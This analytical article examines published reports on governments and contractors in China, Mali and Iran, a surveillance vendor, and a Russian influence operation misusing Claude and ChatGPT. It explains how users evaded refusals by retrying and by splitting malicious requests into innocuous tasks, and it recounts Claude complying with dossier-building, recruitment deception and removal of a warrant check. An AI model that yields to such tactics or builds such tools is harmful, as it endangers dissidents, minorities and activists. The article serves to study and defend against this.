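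Anthropic shut down these operations, along with its other surveillance cases, between January and July 2026. It restricts the use of Claude in China, but proxy services resell access to Western models, Fortune (2026) reported. All four operations used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing who governments target. The four cases support his point about targets, since most of the targets belong to groups that Chinese security agencies have watched for decades, but it is harder to establish how much cheaper the work became.

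### The religious-affairs desk

Anthropic believes the accounts it calls GTG-14020 belonged to an intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government. One operator ran four streams of work at once. Claude translated and summarised sources in several languages and used them to fill in Chinese-language templates with titles such as "clue report" and "personnel research draft". Each template had fields for a target's China-related activities, scandals, and *zhuashou* (literally "a handle to grab"). Anthropic explains that this term for exploitable leverage is used by the United Front Work Department, the Communist Party body that co-opts or pressures groups outside the party.

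The targets included senior Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan government-in-exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The advocacy group Human Rights in China, or HRIC (2026), names the International Campaign for Tibet and Students for a Free Tibet among the Tibetan targets. Some of the people profiled were private citizens, and one taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. The operator collected people's birth dates, birthplaces, immigration dates and social media handles, and floor plans and structural diagrams of religious buildings. Claude had instructions to write from "China's standpoint" and to call Falun Gong an "evil cult", as the Chinese state does. Anthropic mentions no refusal in this case.

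Anthropic writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office producing thousands of investigations a month. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) and Axios repeated the claim. Anthropic gives no source for the earlier staffing, which would not normally be visible from a Claude account. Even 2,000 investigations a month would come to about 90 per working day, or one every five minutes if a single operator read them all. At that pace, an "investigation" can be little more than a completed form that somebody has glanced at. Even so, a careless entry about a person's weak points could hurt them as much as a careful one.

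Anthropic does not state a confidence level for the attribution. User activity suggested that the operators were in China, their targets matched the priorities of the religious-affairs and united front bodies, and one user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Such an officer could work almost anywhere in the government, so the remark is good evidence of a link to the state but weak evidence that the operators worked for a religious-affairs office, which Anthropic calls only likely.

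### Three "stability maintenance" cases

"Stability maintenance" is the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic uses the label GTG-14021 for three operations that it connects to city-level police and state security bodies.

A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate a daily routine of collecting posts through a web browser, querying a government surveillance database, and sending supervisors reports on politically sensitive incidents. One account GTG-14021 monitored belonged to Teacher Li, the exiled dissident who also appeared in the ChatGPT user's reports.

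The second user was at a police academy. Anthropic calls this person a student in one passage and an academic in another. Claude refused to produce a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control". Under the guidance, officials would stop some people from petitioning (taking a grievance to higher authorities), summon others for a coercive "talk", and closely monitor the movements and communications of others. Anthropic does not say whether the guidance reached a police force. It might have been coursework, although the people in it were real.

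In the third operation, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily "situational awareness" briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. The briefings described Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism and major human rights organisations as hostile forces. Someone at the bureau then wrote a manual on the workflow for colleagues, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

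The bureau also asked for details of overseas events, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic considers this the most serious part of the case. Organisers often publish such details, so the risk comes from who is collecting them. CIVICUS Lens' *Transnational repression* cites interviews by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists with 105 Chinese exiles targeted by repression. Half had relatives in China whom the authorities had interrogated or intimidated, often within hours of a protest abroad. To act that fast, officials need to know in advance where to look. Anthropic reports no evidence that the bureau sent anyone to these events.

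Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the three cases. One user overcame a refusal. In another case, Claude complied across many sessions, and the monitoring around it did not stop the work. The second failure seems worse, because a refusal at least leaves a trace that an investigator can follow.

The evidence that these users worked in the security system is stronger than the evidence that their operations were connected. Few outsiders could query a police database. But the only technical link Anthropic describes is that two of the three operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, and unrelated customers routinely share those. Anthropic gives no confidence level for either judgement.

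### A contractor's daily briefings

GTG-14022 did the most ordinary work of the four. Its pipeline collected 15 to 30 or more articles a day from social media and from Western and Taiwanese news outlets. Claude scored each item for political sensitivity, rewrote it in approved terms, and formatted it as a restricted briefing for officials. For example, it changed "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. The operator tracked changes to its manual with version control, and the pipeline produced the briefings with little human involvement.

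The briefings presented dissidents, ethnic minorities, religious organisations, Taiwanese politicians, and labour and student activists as threats to stability. Some recommended enforcement measures that only a government could carry out. Anthropic reports no refusals and saw nothing technically new. It infers from the volume that this was bureaucratic work rather than someone's occasional project. But a small press office could read thirty articles a day, so the manual and the fixed daily schedule are better evidence of bureaucratic work.

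Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor ran the pipeline for government clients, who probably belonged to the state security system or to the united front and propaganda bodies. It has high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same operator. That link is easier to establish because shared infrastructure can tie accounts together, whereas the client's identity has to be inferred from the documents. Other research makes a contractor plausible. *Tall Tales*, by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes phishing and impersonation aimed at Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists since April 2025, and reports a shift towards state-sponsored attacks by private contractors.

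Press summaries blurred some of these distinctions. Axios wrote that the Chinese government had used Claude to score posts for sensitivity and then pick targets for "control". Anthropic's overview mentions both activities in one sentence, but its case studies attribute the scoring to this probable contractor and the ten names to the police academy user. Nothing published shows a single system that flagged sensitive posts and then used them to name people for the police to summon.

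### Recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria

In the case Anthropic calls GTG-14010, Claude helped an operator talk to the targets. The operator wanted information about armed Uyghur groups that had recently joined the new Syrian army and that China designates as terrorists. The operator used separate tools to extract messages in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude sorted the material into structured records in Chinese, matched identities across platforms, and profiled people who might be open to an approach because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment.

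The operator knew no Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert consultant, checking whether the deception was convincing. The operator offered people money to report on the armed units. Claude formatted the results, which Anthropic suspects were meant for a case officer, an intelligence employee who handles informants.

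Many governments try to recruit informants close to armed groups they consider terrorist, but the rest of this work is harder to defend as counterterrorism. The operator located Uyghur businesses in Syria and picked out people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Pressure through those relatives works only if security officials inside China cooperate. There was also a plan to silence Uyghur diaspora journalists, notably at the *Uyghur Post*, through mass complaints to platforms and amplification by automated accounts. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) notes that this remained a plan.

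Claude declined several requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale, but the recruitment went ahead with its help. Anthropic says the operation was aligned with the Chinese government, but it has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for state security rather than a state agency. The operator had also drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at government bureaus, as a company seeking public contracts would.

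### Why refusals miss office work

Most of the work in these operations was translating texts, summarising them, extracting names and dates, and putting the results into a set format. Offices everywhere use chatbots for such tasks. HRIC, for instance, publishes a monthly digest of dozens of news items about Chinese censorship and surveillance, some about named activists. Anyone using Claude to prepare such a digest would make many of the same requests as GTG-14022. Blocking summaries of articles about Tibetan exiles would mostly affect journalists, scholars and Tibetans.

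As with a single translated post, the text does not show the model who it is for. A list of Tibetan campaigners may be for a conference organiser or a security bureau. If it is for a bureau, the consequences also depend on whether an official files the list or telephones a campaigner's parents.

In the Syrian case, Claude refused requests that named the abuse, such as covert interrogation. But it kept helping with the translation, which made the recruitment possible for someone who knew no Arabic.

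Automation adds to the difficulty. Once a daily routine is running, it sends nearly the same request each morning with new articles attached, without a person who might ask for something more revealing.

This explanation doesn't excuse everything that got through, because some of the prompts were suspicious even when read alone. The religious-affairs templates had a field for leverage over named people, and two of the operations told Claude that it was an analyst serving the Chinese state. A role-play instruction is weak evidence, since novelists and scholars of China might use one too, but a model has good reason to refuse immediately when the instruction comes with a private person's birth date and a space for their scandals. Anthropic appears to agree, because it is using the findings from the "stability maintenance" cases to train its models as well as to build new safeguards. Better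 refusals could stop some of the dossiers but would do much less to stop the article summaries.

### What gave the users away

Users kept their offices' habits when using Claude, which made the investigators' work easier. Most of the clues have other possible explanations, so they are stronger evidence in combination.

| Clue | Where it appeared | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Government report templates | GTG-14020, GTG-14021, GTG-14022 | A vendor or student copying the format |
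| Official vocabulary, such as "stability maintenance" | GTG-14020, GTG-14021, GTG-14022 | State media, academics and companies use many of the same terms |
| A user's statement about their own job | GTG-14020 | Boasting |
| An internal manual for the routine | GTG-14021, GTG-14022 | Any organised team might write one |
| Queries to a government surveillance database | GTG-14021 | Very few, if the connection was real |
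| Tenders for government bureaus | GTG-14010 | A company that has no such clients yet |

Vocabulary can be an especially misleading clue. *Zhuashou*, for example, is also common management jargon in China for a practical starting point, so a search for it would return many business plans. Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to any of the four operations. The official terms may have triggered a flag, or investigators may have noticed them only after something else led them to the accounts.

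Users can also easily leave out keywords. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, propose that companies look instead for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, profiling of personal vulnerabilities, and inference of political leanings. The three work with Citizen Lab and based their analysis on Anthropic's cases. Their test would fit GTG-14010 very well, since the operator did something close to all four. It would fit GTG-14022 poorly, because that pipeline monitored and scored what people published, but Anthropic describes no attempt to locate anyone or find their vulnerabilities. The test might also miss the police academy user, who needed only one prompt to produce a report that sorted people into enforcement categories.

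A combination of activities can also look like misuse when it isn't. Researchers who document war crimes monitor social media, work out where a video was filmed, and record which side people support. Vulnerability profiling is the strongest sign of misuse on the list, because few legitimate projects need to know which members of a community are in debt and have family in Xinjiang.

### The people on the lists

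Anthropic's report gives shutdown dates but no starting dates for the four operations, and it does not say how long any of them ran. Phrases such as "daily" and "many sessions" show that some of the work was regular, but they could describe a few weeks or most of a year.

Even less is known about what happened to the people named. Anthropic does not report whether police summoned any of the ten citizens, whether anyone in Syria took the money, or whether officials approached relatives in Xinjiang. Pundyk and colleagues note that the published cases do not show that this reconnaissance led to physical attacks. An AI company would rarely see such evidence, since its records end when the user copies the document out. There is still reason for concern, because Freedom House, an American rights organisation, named China the leading perpetrator of transnational repression in 2025, according to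 The Straits Times' *‘Transnational repression’ worsened in 2025* (2026).

The targets may not have known they were on a list. Anthropic published its account on 10 September, at least six weeks after it shut down the last of its surveillance cases and perhaps eight months after the first. In it, Anthropic mentions sharing intelligence with partners and authorities, but not warning the targets. HRIC wants companies to inform the public promptly. Pundyk and colleagues recommend notices to whole communities, in their own languages, because a Claude user's targets are often not Anthropic customers and the company may have no way to reach them. That could work for Tibetan organisations abroad or the organisers of a march in Vancouver. It would be much harder for the ten citizens in China, where a message from an American company about a police list could itself draw police attention to them.

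## Surveillance software built with Claude for Iran and Mali

Most of the Chinese users had Claude read and write documents, while people working for security services in Mali and Iran used it mainly to write software. A ban does less in these cases, because the software keeps running after its author loses access to Claude.

In Mali, a West African country under military rule, Anthropic traced the development of a surveillance platform named "Lakana 360" to a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. The subscriber was working with the state intelligence service, the Agence nationale de la sécurité d'État (ANSE), and used Claude for most of the engineering. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards between them. Anthropic calls the case GTG-50027.

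### What Lakana 360 does

The bottom layer of the platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other functions draw on that data:

- recognising people by their voice when they switch SIM cards;
- flagging people who use encryption or a VPN;
- inferring that a secret meeting has taken place;
- keeping watch lists of people, tied to particular areas on a map;
- matching people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registers;
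- writing an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters.

Much of this is old technology. Phone companies everywhere keep call records for billing, and only the dossiers need a language model. The harm comes from combining the parts. A phone number identifies a SIM card, the civil registry can supply a name, and voice recognition links that person to any new SIM they buy. An officer then gets a readable summary without needing to know how to search the databases.

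A readable summary can still be wrong. Suppose the platform compares one recording with a voice sample for every SIM card and makes a false match once in 100,000 comparisons. A single search would produce about 250 false matches. The platform could also mistake a family or a congregation for a secret meeting, because it infers meetings from phones that gather in one place. Flagging people who use encryption is troubling for another reason, which is that it treats a common precaution as grounds for suspicion. Even if the service can't read the messages, it learns who is sending them.

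It is less certain how much of the country the platform watches. Anthropic writes in its case study that Lakana 360 "monitors" the 25 million SIM cards, but in its overview it calls the platform "capable" of surveillance on all three networks. An AFP story, Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), also uses the more cautious wording, but AfriqueITNews' *Le Mali a utilisé l’IA Claude pour espionner ses citoyens* (2026), an editorial in the African technology press, says the system scans the cards constantly. Anthropic does say the platform is deployed, and the engineer who built it was in a good position to know. But Anthropic gives no count of dossiers and does not say whether the phone companies agreed to hand over their customers' data. It is safest to read the 25 million figure as the size of the networks the platform was built to cover.

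### How the warrant requirement disappeared

Anthropic says Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records are disclosed, but it does not name the law. Mali has had a data protection law since 2013 and an authority to apply it (Journal du Mali, 2026). A 2019 cybercrime law lets investigators search computers and seize data in criminal investigations, according to the Council of Europe's *Politiques / stratégies en matière de cybercriminalité*.

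The component of Lakana 360 that writes dossiers originally required a warrant. The "operator", by which Anthropic appears to mean the person directing the work and not a phone company, then asked for this requirement to be removed. The component was reclassified as a "national pipeline", with the warrant control off by default and no limit on how long the data would be kept. ANSE's officers could then request a dossier on any number without being prompted for legal authority.

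The law stayed the same, so an officer might still need a court order, but the software would no longer require one. The change also removes a safeguard, because a system that requires a warrant can record which court approved each search. Without those records, a judge investigating abuses of Lakana 360 might have much less evidence. Anthropic describes the change only for the dossier component, so other parts of the platform may still require a warrant, or may never have required one.

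Turning off a check is easy to program, but this setting was the only thing that prevented an intelligence officer from getting a file on anyone with a phone. Anthropic mentions no refusal by Claude at this point or anywhere else in the Malian case.

### Why the ban left the platform running

Anthropic closed the consultant's account sometime between January and July 2026. By then the platform ran entirely on computers in Mali, with a language model installed locally. Anthropic acknowledges that it disrupted the consultant's design and software work "but not the deployment of the platform". The case study's heading, which refers to disrupting a national interception platform, therefore overstates the effect of the ban.

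According to Anthropic's overview, Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers. One passage in the case study could suggest that Claude wrote them, because it says the consultant directed Claude to generate dossiers on phone numbers, but the overview fits the other evidence better. If the platform had sent each request to Claude, closing the account would have stopped the dossiers, at least until someone connected another model.

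Axios wrote that the Malian government "ultimately just deployed" the platform locally using other models. Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some actors switch to open-source models when the company's safeguards or bans cause them too much trouble, but nothing in Anthropic's account shows that this happened in Mali. An intelligence service has good reasons to keep such a system on its own machines anyway, since every dossier request sent to an American company would reveal whom the service was interested in.

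AfriqueITNews concluded that the ban had no effect on the ground and called AI the "irrevocable" architect of a repressive apparatus. The conclusion about the ban is fair for the system as it stood that day. But "irrevocable" goes too far, because software connected to three mobile networks needs maintenance whenever a network changes its equipment or how it stores data. Without Claude, the consultant has to do that work by hand, hire someone or use another company's coding model. This probably delays ANSE's repairs and new features somewhat, but nobody has published evidence of how long the delay has been.

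### What the security services do to their targets

Mali's government faces an insurgency and has legitimate reasons to intercept some calls. On 25 April 2026, jihadist and separatist forces attacked several cities and killed the defence minister. Court orders are meant to protect people who merely oppose the government from such interception, and evidence from human rights groups and journalists suggests that little else in Mali would protect them.

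In *Mali* (2026), Amnesty International says it has documented a pattern of enforced disappearances by ANSE's agents. The best-known recent victim is Mountaga Tall, a lawyer and former minister who opposed the dissolution of Mali's political parties. Armed men took him from Bamako in early May 2026, and his son vanished two weeks later after a phone call asking him to bring his father some belongings. Human Rights Watch's *Critic of Mali’s Junta Forcibly Disappeared Six Months On* (2026) reports that masked gunmen have since abducted other political figures and their relatives, a method associated with Malian intelligence.

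The French broadcaster RFI's *Mali* reported in December that Tall had been held at ANSE's headquarters for seven months without any legal proceedings. According to RFI's sources, he was suspected of a part in the April attacks, which people close to him dismissed as fanciful. A Malian security source defended the detention by saying that all laws fall silent when the country's security is at stake. If an agency takes this view, a warrant prompt would be unlikely to restrain it.

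Other detainees have described or suffered similar treatment. El Bachir Thiam, a member of a dissolved opposition party whom masked agents seized in May 2025, told RFI that he eventually stopped counting the deaths in custody. RFI also reported on four pro-democracy activists who were abducted in May 2026 and held in secret for almost six months. They reappeared on 20 October, when Mali's cybercrime prosecutors had them formally jailed. One of them is accused over phone exchanges with an opponent in exile.

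That accusation concerns the kind of contact Lakana 360 could expose, but nothing published connects the platform to his case or to any other arrest. Security officers can also read someone's messages by taking their phone, and many arrests in Mali require no surveillance. CPJ's *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026) reports that the authorities detained a newspaper publisher over something he said on a popular television programme. Another journalist received two years in prison for a published commentary about the president of neighbouring Niger. Lakana 360 would let a security service that already acts on public statements also see whom people call in private.

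The reaction since September has come mainly from the African press, and there is no known reply from the Malian government. PressAfrik's *Mali : Anthropic dénonce l’utilisation de l'IA Claude par les services de renseignement* (2026) relayed Anthropic's findings in detail to French-speaking readers in the region. In Senegal, EnQuête's *Les États africains face à l’urgence d’une riposte continentale* (2026) used the case to argue for closer cooperation on cybersecurity among African states. It acknowledged that surveillance technology can serve legitimate ends but raised questions about proportionality and oversight. It reported that Anthropic had interrupted the activities but did not mention that the platform was still running. Cooperation between governments would help against foreign hackers, but it offers Malians less protection from surveillance by their own government.

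### Two Iranian units and a shared case system

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it tracks together as GTG-34007. It has high confidence that both were associated with Iranian paramilitary domestic security bodies, though it does not say which ones. There was evidence that the units had responded to tasks from senior officials and had vetted candidates for government posts. Together, these activities make a close connection to the state hard to doubt, although a private company might do one of them under contract.

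The units had no code or staff in common, but both fed the results of their surveillance into a case-management system called "Arman". Provincial units send material to a central infrastructure, and each person's file has space for a national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, as well as a tab labelled "action". Anthropic does not say what officials entered there. The shared system is a much stronger link than the shared VPN exit point in the Chinese "stability maintenance" cases because, unlike a VPN, a security service's case files are not open to the public.

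One unit was a large organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to keep a database of Iranians' identity records and to have monitored and profiled 6,388 people in one year. That is about 18 people a day across the whole country, which an organisation of this size could easily manage with or without AI. The figure is therefore better evidence of the organisation's activity than of Claude's contribution to it. The organisation also reported the figure itself and had reasons to appear active.

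Claude's part is clearer in the organisation's analysis of 155,216 tweets. The unit wanted to find what it regarded as opposition sentiment and map the connections between accounts. The analysis produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. For the people behind those accounts, being listed could be the first step towards a file in "Arman". Anthropic does not report what happened to them.

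The same unit had Claude build a web interface for "Arman", using the source code of the system behind it. This exposed part of an Iranian security system to an American company, much as the Chinese police user had exposed internal reports, and it may be how Anthropic learned what the files contain. Both units independently used Claude to fix the same technical and usability problems with "Arman", which suggests that the official software was frustrating to work with.

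The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to do its software engineering. It produced tools for identifying the people behind messaging accounts and phone numbers, a fake page for collecting national identity details, and a bot for filing mass complaints on Telegram. Its main product was a Firefox extension that harvested the identities of social media users in bulk and was disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times. The extension was finished and in use before the ban.

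Claude refused when users openly asked it to profile people or write propaganda, but it did not refuse many of the requests for surveillance software. Anthropic does not say how many requests of either kind there were. Some of the difference is understandable, because hospitals, courts and insurers also use case-management systems. A field for a person's beliefs is harder to justify, and a page built to trick people into giving up their identity details has few innocent uses. Sorting people by their opposition to a government, as the tweet analysis did, is also profiling, even if the request calls it sentiment analysis.

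In a third Iranian case, an account that Anthropic calls GTG-30005 used Claude both to compile information on US naval forces in the region and to work on surveillance software. It designed components of a domestic surveillance platform that would combine car number plate reading with the interception of mobile phone identifiers. It also built tools to analyse the membership of a private Telegram group with 244 members. Anthropic says the account was developing software for Iranian state systems, but does not say whether the platform ever went into service.

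### Malware aimed at people in Iran

The Iranian actor GTG-30006 developed malware and phishing pages for use against people in Iran. The pages offered tools for getting around censorship or carried the branding of an invented Persian-language news outlet. They were meant to deliver malicious content only to visitors from Iran. The offer of circumvention tools selects for victims who are more likely than most to have something to fear from the authorities.

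Anthropic describes the toolkit as oriented towards surveilling individuals, and much of it was designed to capture private communications. Anthropic calls the actor Iranian but does not attribute the work to the government. A security service would have reason to choose these targets, but criminals also steal passwords from people who download unofficial software, so the evidence of a state link is weaker here than for the "Arman" units.

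The actor used free accounts in 16 separate organisations on Claude's service, each with a single operator. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the actor divided the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. Many of those tasks looked like ordinary web development.

A nine-in-ten refusal rate might be enough against a single casual user, but it is less reassuring against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request will often refuse a close variation too. The figure also leaves out the divided-up requests, where Claude did worse and for which Anthropic gives no rate. Those requests are probably a better guide to how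 the malware was made.

Anthropic saw the actor use Claude to build and test the tools, but not to run live operations. Someone may still have used the tools, since the actor could have launched the finished code without Claude.

### S2T and the value of an early ban

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic concluded that the work was done by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which public sources suggest is an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence products. The platform, tracked as GTG-54009, analysed the social media activity of people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Its likely customers were Arabic-speaking and based in the Gulf.

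The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for every answer. The demographic groups were urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. The platform also separated diaspora members into supporters and opponents of their government. The results went into formal Arabic briefings in the style of a government report, which broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-narratives.

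Anthropic found the project while it was still a pilot, but the suspected later stages were more intrusive. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T product brochure found among leaked Colombian military files. According to Anthropic's summary, the services described in the investigation included using fake accounts to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collecting member lists, and then phishing and breaking into devices. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets before the ban, and it could not independently confirm those stages.

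Anthropic says its findings corroborate the 2023 investigation. The match is valuable because a brochure describes what a company wants customers to believe it can do, whereas the account showed someone building part of such a product. But Anthropic does not explain how it identified S2T. The resemblance to the brochure is real confirmation if investigators got the name from registration details or the user's own documents, but it counts for less if the brochure helped them settle on S2T.

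The account had also generated more than 255 invented social media identities, which wrote in Persian, Arabic, English and German and took both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic suggests that the vendor was stocking up on fake accounts for later use. In its list of indicators, however, Anthropic describes such handles as part of a "synthetic training corpus" and says it does not believe that anyone had used them operationally. That wording suggests that S2T may also have been using text from Claude to train or test its own classifier.

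If so, the timing of the ban was especially important. In the pilot, Claude read the posts and sorted their authors, so losing the account stopped the analysis. Once finished, a classifier could have done the sorting on the vendor's or a customer's own computers, and a ban would then have achieved about as much as it did in Mali. S2T could still start again with another company's model, but it would have to rebuild part of the work. Anthropic doesn't report what S2T did next, but it gave indicators to partners who follow the surveillance industry.

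### Continuing use and finished software

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how its investigators work, describes a ban as a way to "cut off access to Claude". A ban's effect depends on whether the operator still needs the model. The religious-affairs office in China needed it for every new dossier, so a ban interrupted the work until the office found a replacement. The Malian consultant needed Claude while writing Lakana 360, but ANSE doesn't need it to run the platform. Some projects fall in between because an organisation can use a model both to write its software and in its daily work.

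| Case | Work that needed Claude | Stage at the time of the ban | What the operator could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakana 360 | Design and programming | Deployed in Mali | The whole platform, with its local model |
| The national unit using "Arman" | Tweet analysis and programming | Analysis already done | The list of 39 accounts and any finished part of the interface |
| The Qom unit | Programming | Browser extension in use | The extension and other finished tools |
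| GTG-30006 | Programming and testing | No live operations seen on Claude | Any working malware |
| S2T | Sorting people and writing fake identities | Pilot | Code, results and invented identities |

The same problem arises with other kinds of software. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help develop weapons guidance software. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that did not rely on Claude.

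Other companies can sometimes act where the AI developer can't. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can block extensions it knows to be malicious, and social networks can look for signs that someone is harvesting their users' details, so sharing indicators is especially useful against the Qom unit's extension. Other companies have fewer ways to obstruct Lakana 360, which runs on government computers. The companies best placed to do so are the three mobile networks, but they operate under the authority of the Malian government, which wants their data.

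An early ban is far more useful than a late one, but early evidence is usually weaker. In its first weeks, a platform like Lakana 360 might consist of a database, a login page and some code for reading call records, all of which a phone company would need to investigate billing fraud. The purpose becomes clearer as the developer adds voice recognition, watch lists and a way to bypass the warrant requirement, but by then much of the software exists. Anthropic does not say when the Malian project began or when it first noticed the account, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed an earlier chance to intervene.

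Investigators may also want to leave an account open for a while to learn who is behind it and find related accounts. If the account is used for office work, waiting allows another few days of briefings, which can be serious for the people in them but stop when the account closes. An extra week of software development, however, may be enough to complete a component that the operator can use for years. A company that suspects someone is building a surveillance system therefore has good reason to suspend the account before confirming who is behind it, even at the risk of suspending an honest developer.

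Refusals also matter more for software, because refusing to write a component can prevent harm that a later ban could not undo. But in the "Arman" case, Claude was more likely to refuse when openly asked for a profile than when asked for the software that would collect the information.

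## Influence operations behind false fronts: Russia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates

Influence operations like Lakana 360 can outlast an AI company's ban, since many depend on websites, employees and press contacts that the company has no power over. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators ran a research centre with real employees in Latin America, and the Iranian operators invented seven journalists.

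### A research centre with real employees

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after "Mia Clark", a persona the operators presented as head of the Social Research Center (SRC). *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre said it studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of it interfered in the domestic politics of Argentina and Bolivia. The research topic may have been useful as cover because it was so far removed from the war.

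The operators, writing as Mia Clark, hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports. OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research. It said the employees apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

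The evidence that Russians controlled the centre comes from documents they drafted with ChatGPT. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article based on NBC News reporting, says these documents discussed salaries and whom to hire and dismiss. OpenAI inferred that the operators ran the centre rather than merely watching it. The inference is sound because outsiders rarely decide who gets paid.

Several news stories said the centre itself spread anti-Ukrainian propaganda, but Lautman describes researchers producing legitimate work for people who hid their links to Moscow. If she is right, the operators may have set up the centre to build credibility they could use later. Either way, the front was hard to detect from outside. Employees who believe their employer is genuine use their own names and write their own prose, which removes most of the clues that investigators look for in fake accounts. OpenAI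 called the operation the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted since its reports began.

### Forged emails and recordings

The operators' best-documented success was in Peru. By their own account, in May 2026 they used an email address to pose as the education authority for Lima, the capital, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a drive for Ukrainian independence around the Second World War, and some nationalists admire him for it, but he is hated in Poland because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators wrote that some schools had complied and sent back photographs.

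KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, describes what followed. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event had taken place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. The story about the school event was persuasive because part of it was true. A reporter who called the school could have confirmed the event, but only the education authority could have said that the instruction was fake.

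According to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian news report, the operators also claimed that a fake email had persuaded schools in Ecuador to hold a ceremony with an oath of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and Erik Prince, the former head of the American private military company Blackwater. OpenAI found matching stories in the Ecuadorian press and a denial from the education ministry.

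Other fakes were presented as leaks. In March 2026 the operators circulated a recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. A video that spread on TikTok that month falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using front companies to recruit men to fight for Ukraine. In May, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, a forged recording of a water company employee warned that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. The operation also produced misleading material about Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

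### What the operators did with ChatGPT

Very little of the campaign required ChatGPT. The operators, who wrote in Russian and connected through VPNs, mainly used it to draft reports on their work for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them make campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A minority of the work did involve using ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts for audio recordings. Refusing every request for a forgery would therefore have left most of the campaign intact.

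Office paperwork exposed activity that had mostly happened elsewhere, as it did with the Chinese police user who planned the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut, like many people who use AI, and that it helped get them caught.

The operators' paperwork is also unreliable. In some sessions they asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian influence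 network also known as La Compania.

Politology grew out of the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Wagner mercenary group. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories and its partners reported on leaked documents indicating that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, later took control of it. The "Dark Clark" operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They may have belonged to it, but people falsely claiming credit for its achievements would also have wanted to read about it. OpenAI reported the possible connection but did not attribute the campaign to Politology or to any part of the Russian state.

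### The Category 5 rating

OpenAI gave "Dark Clark" its first Category 5 rating on the Breakout Scale because it saw evidence that the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly.

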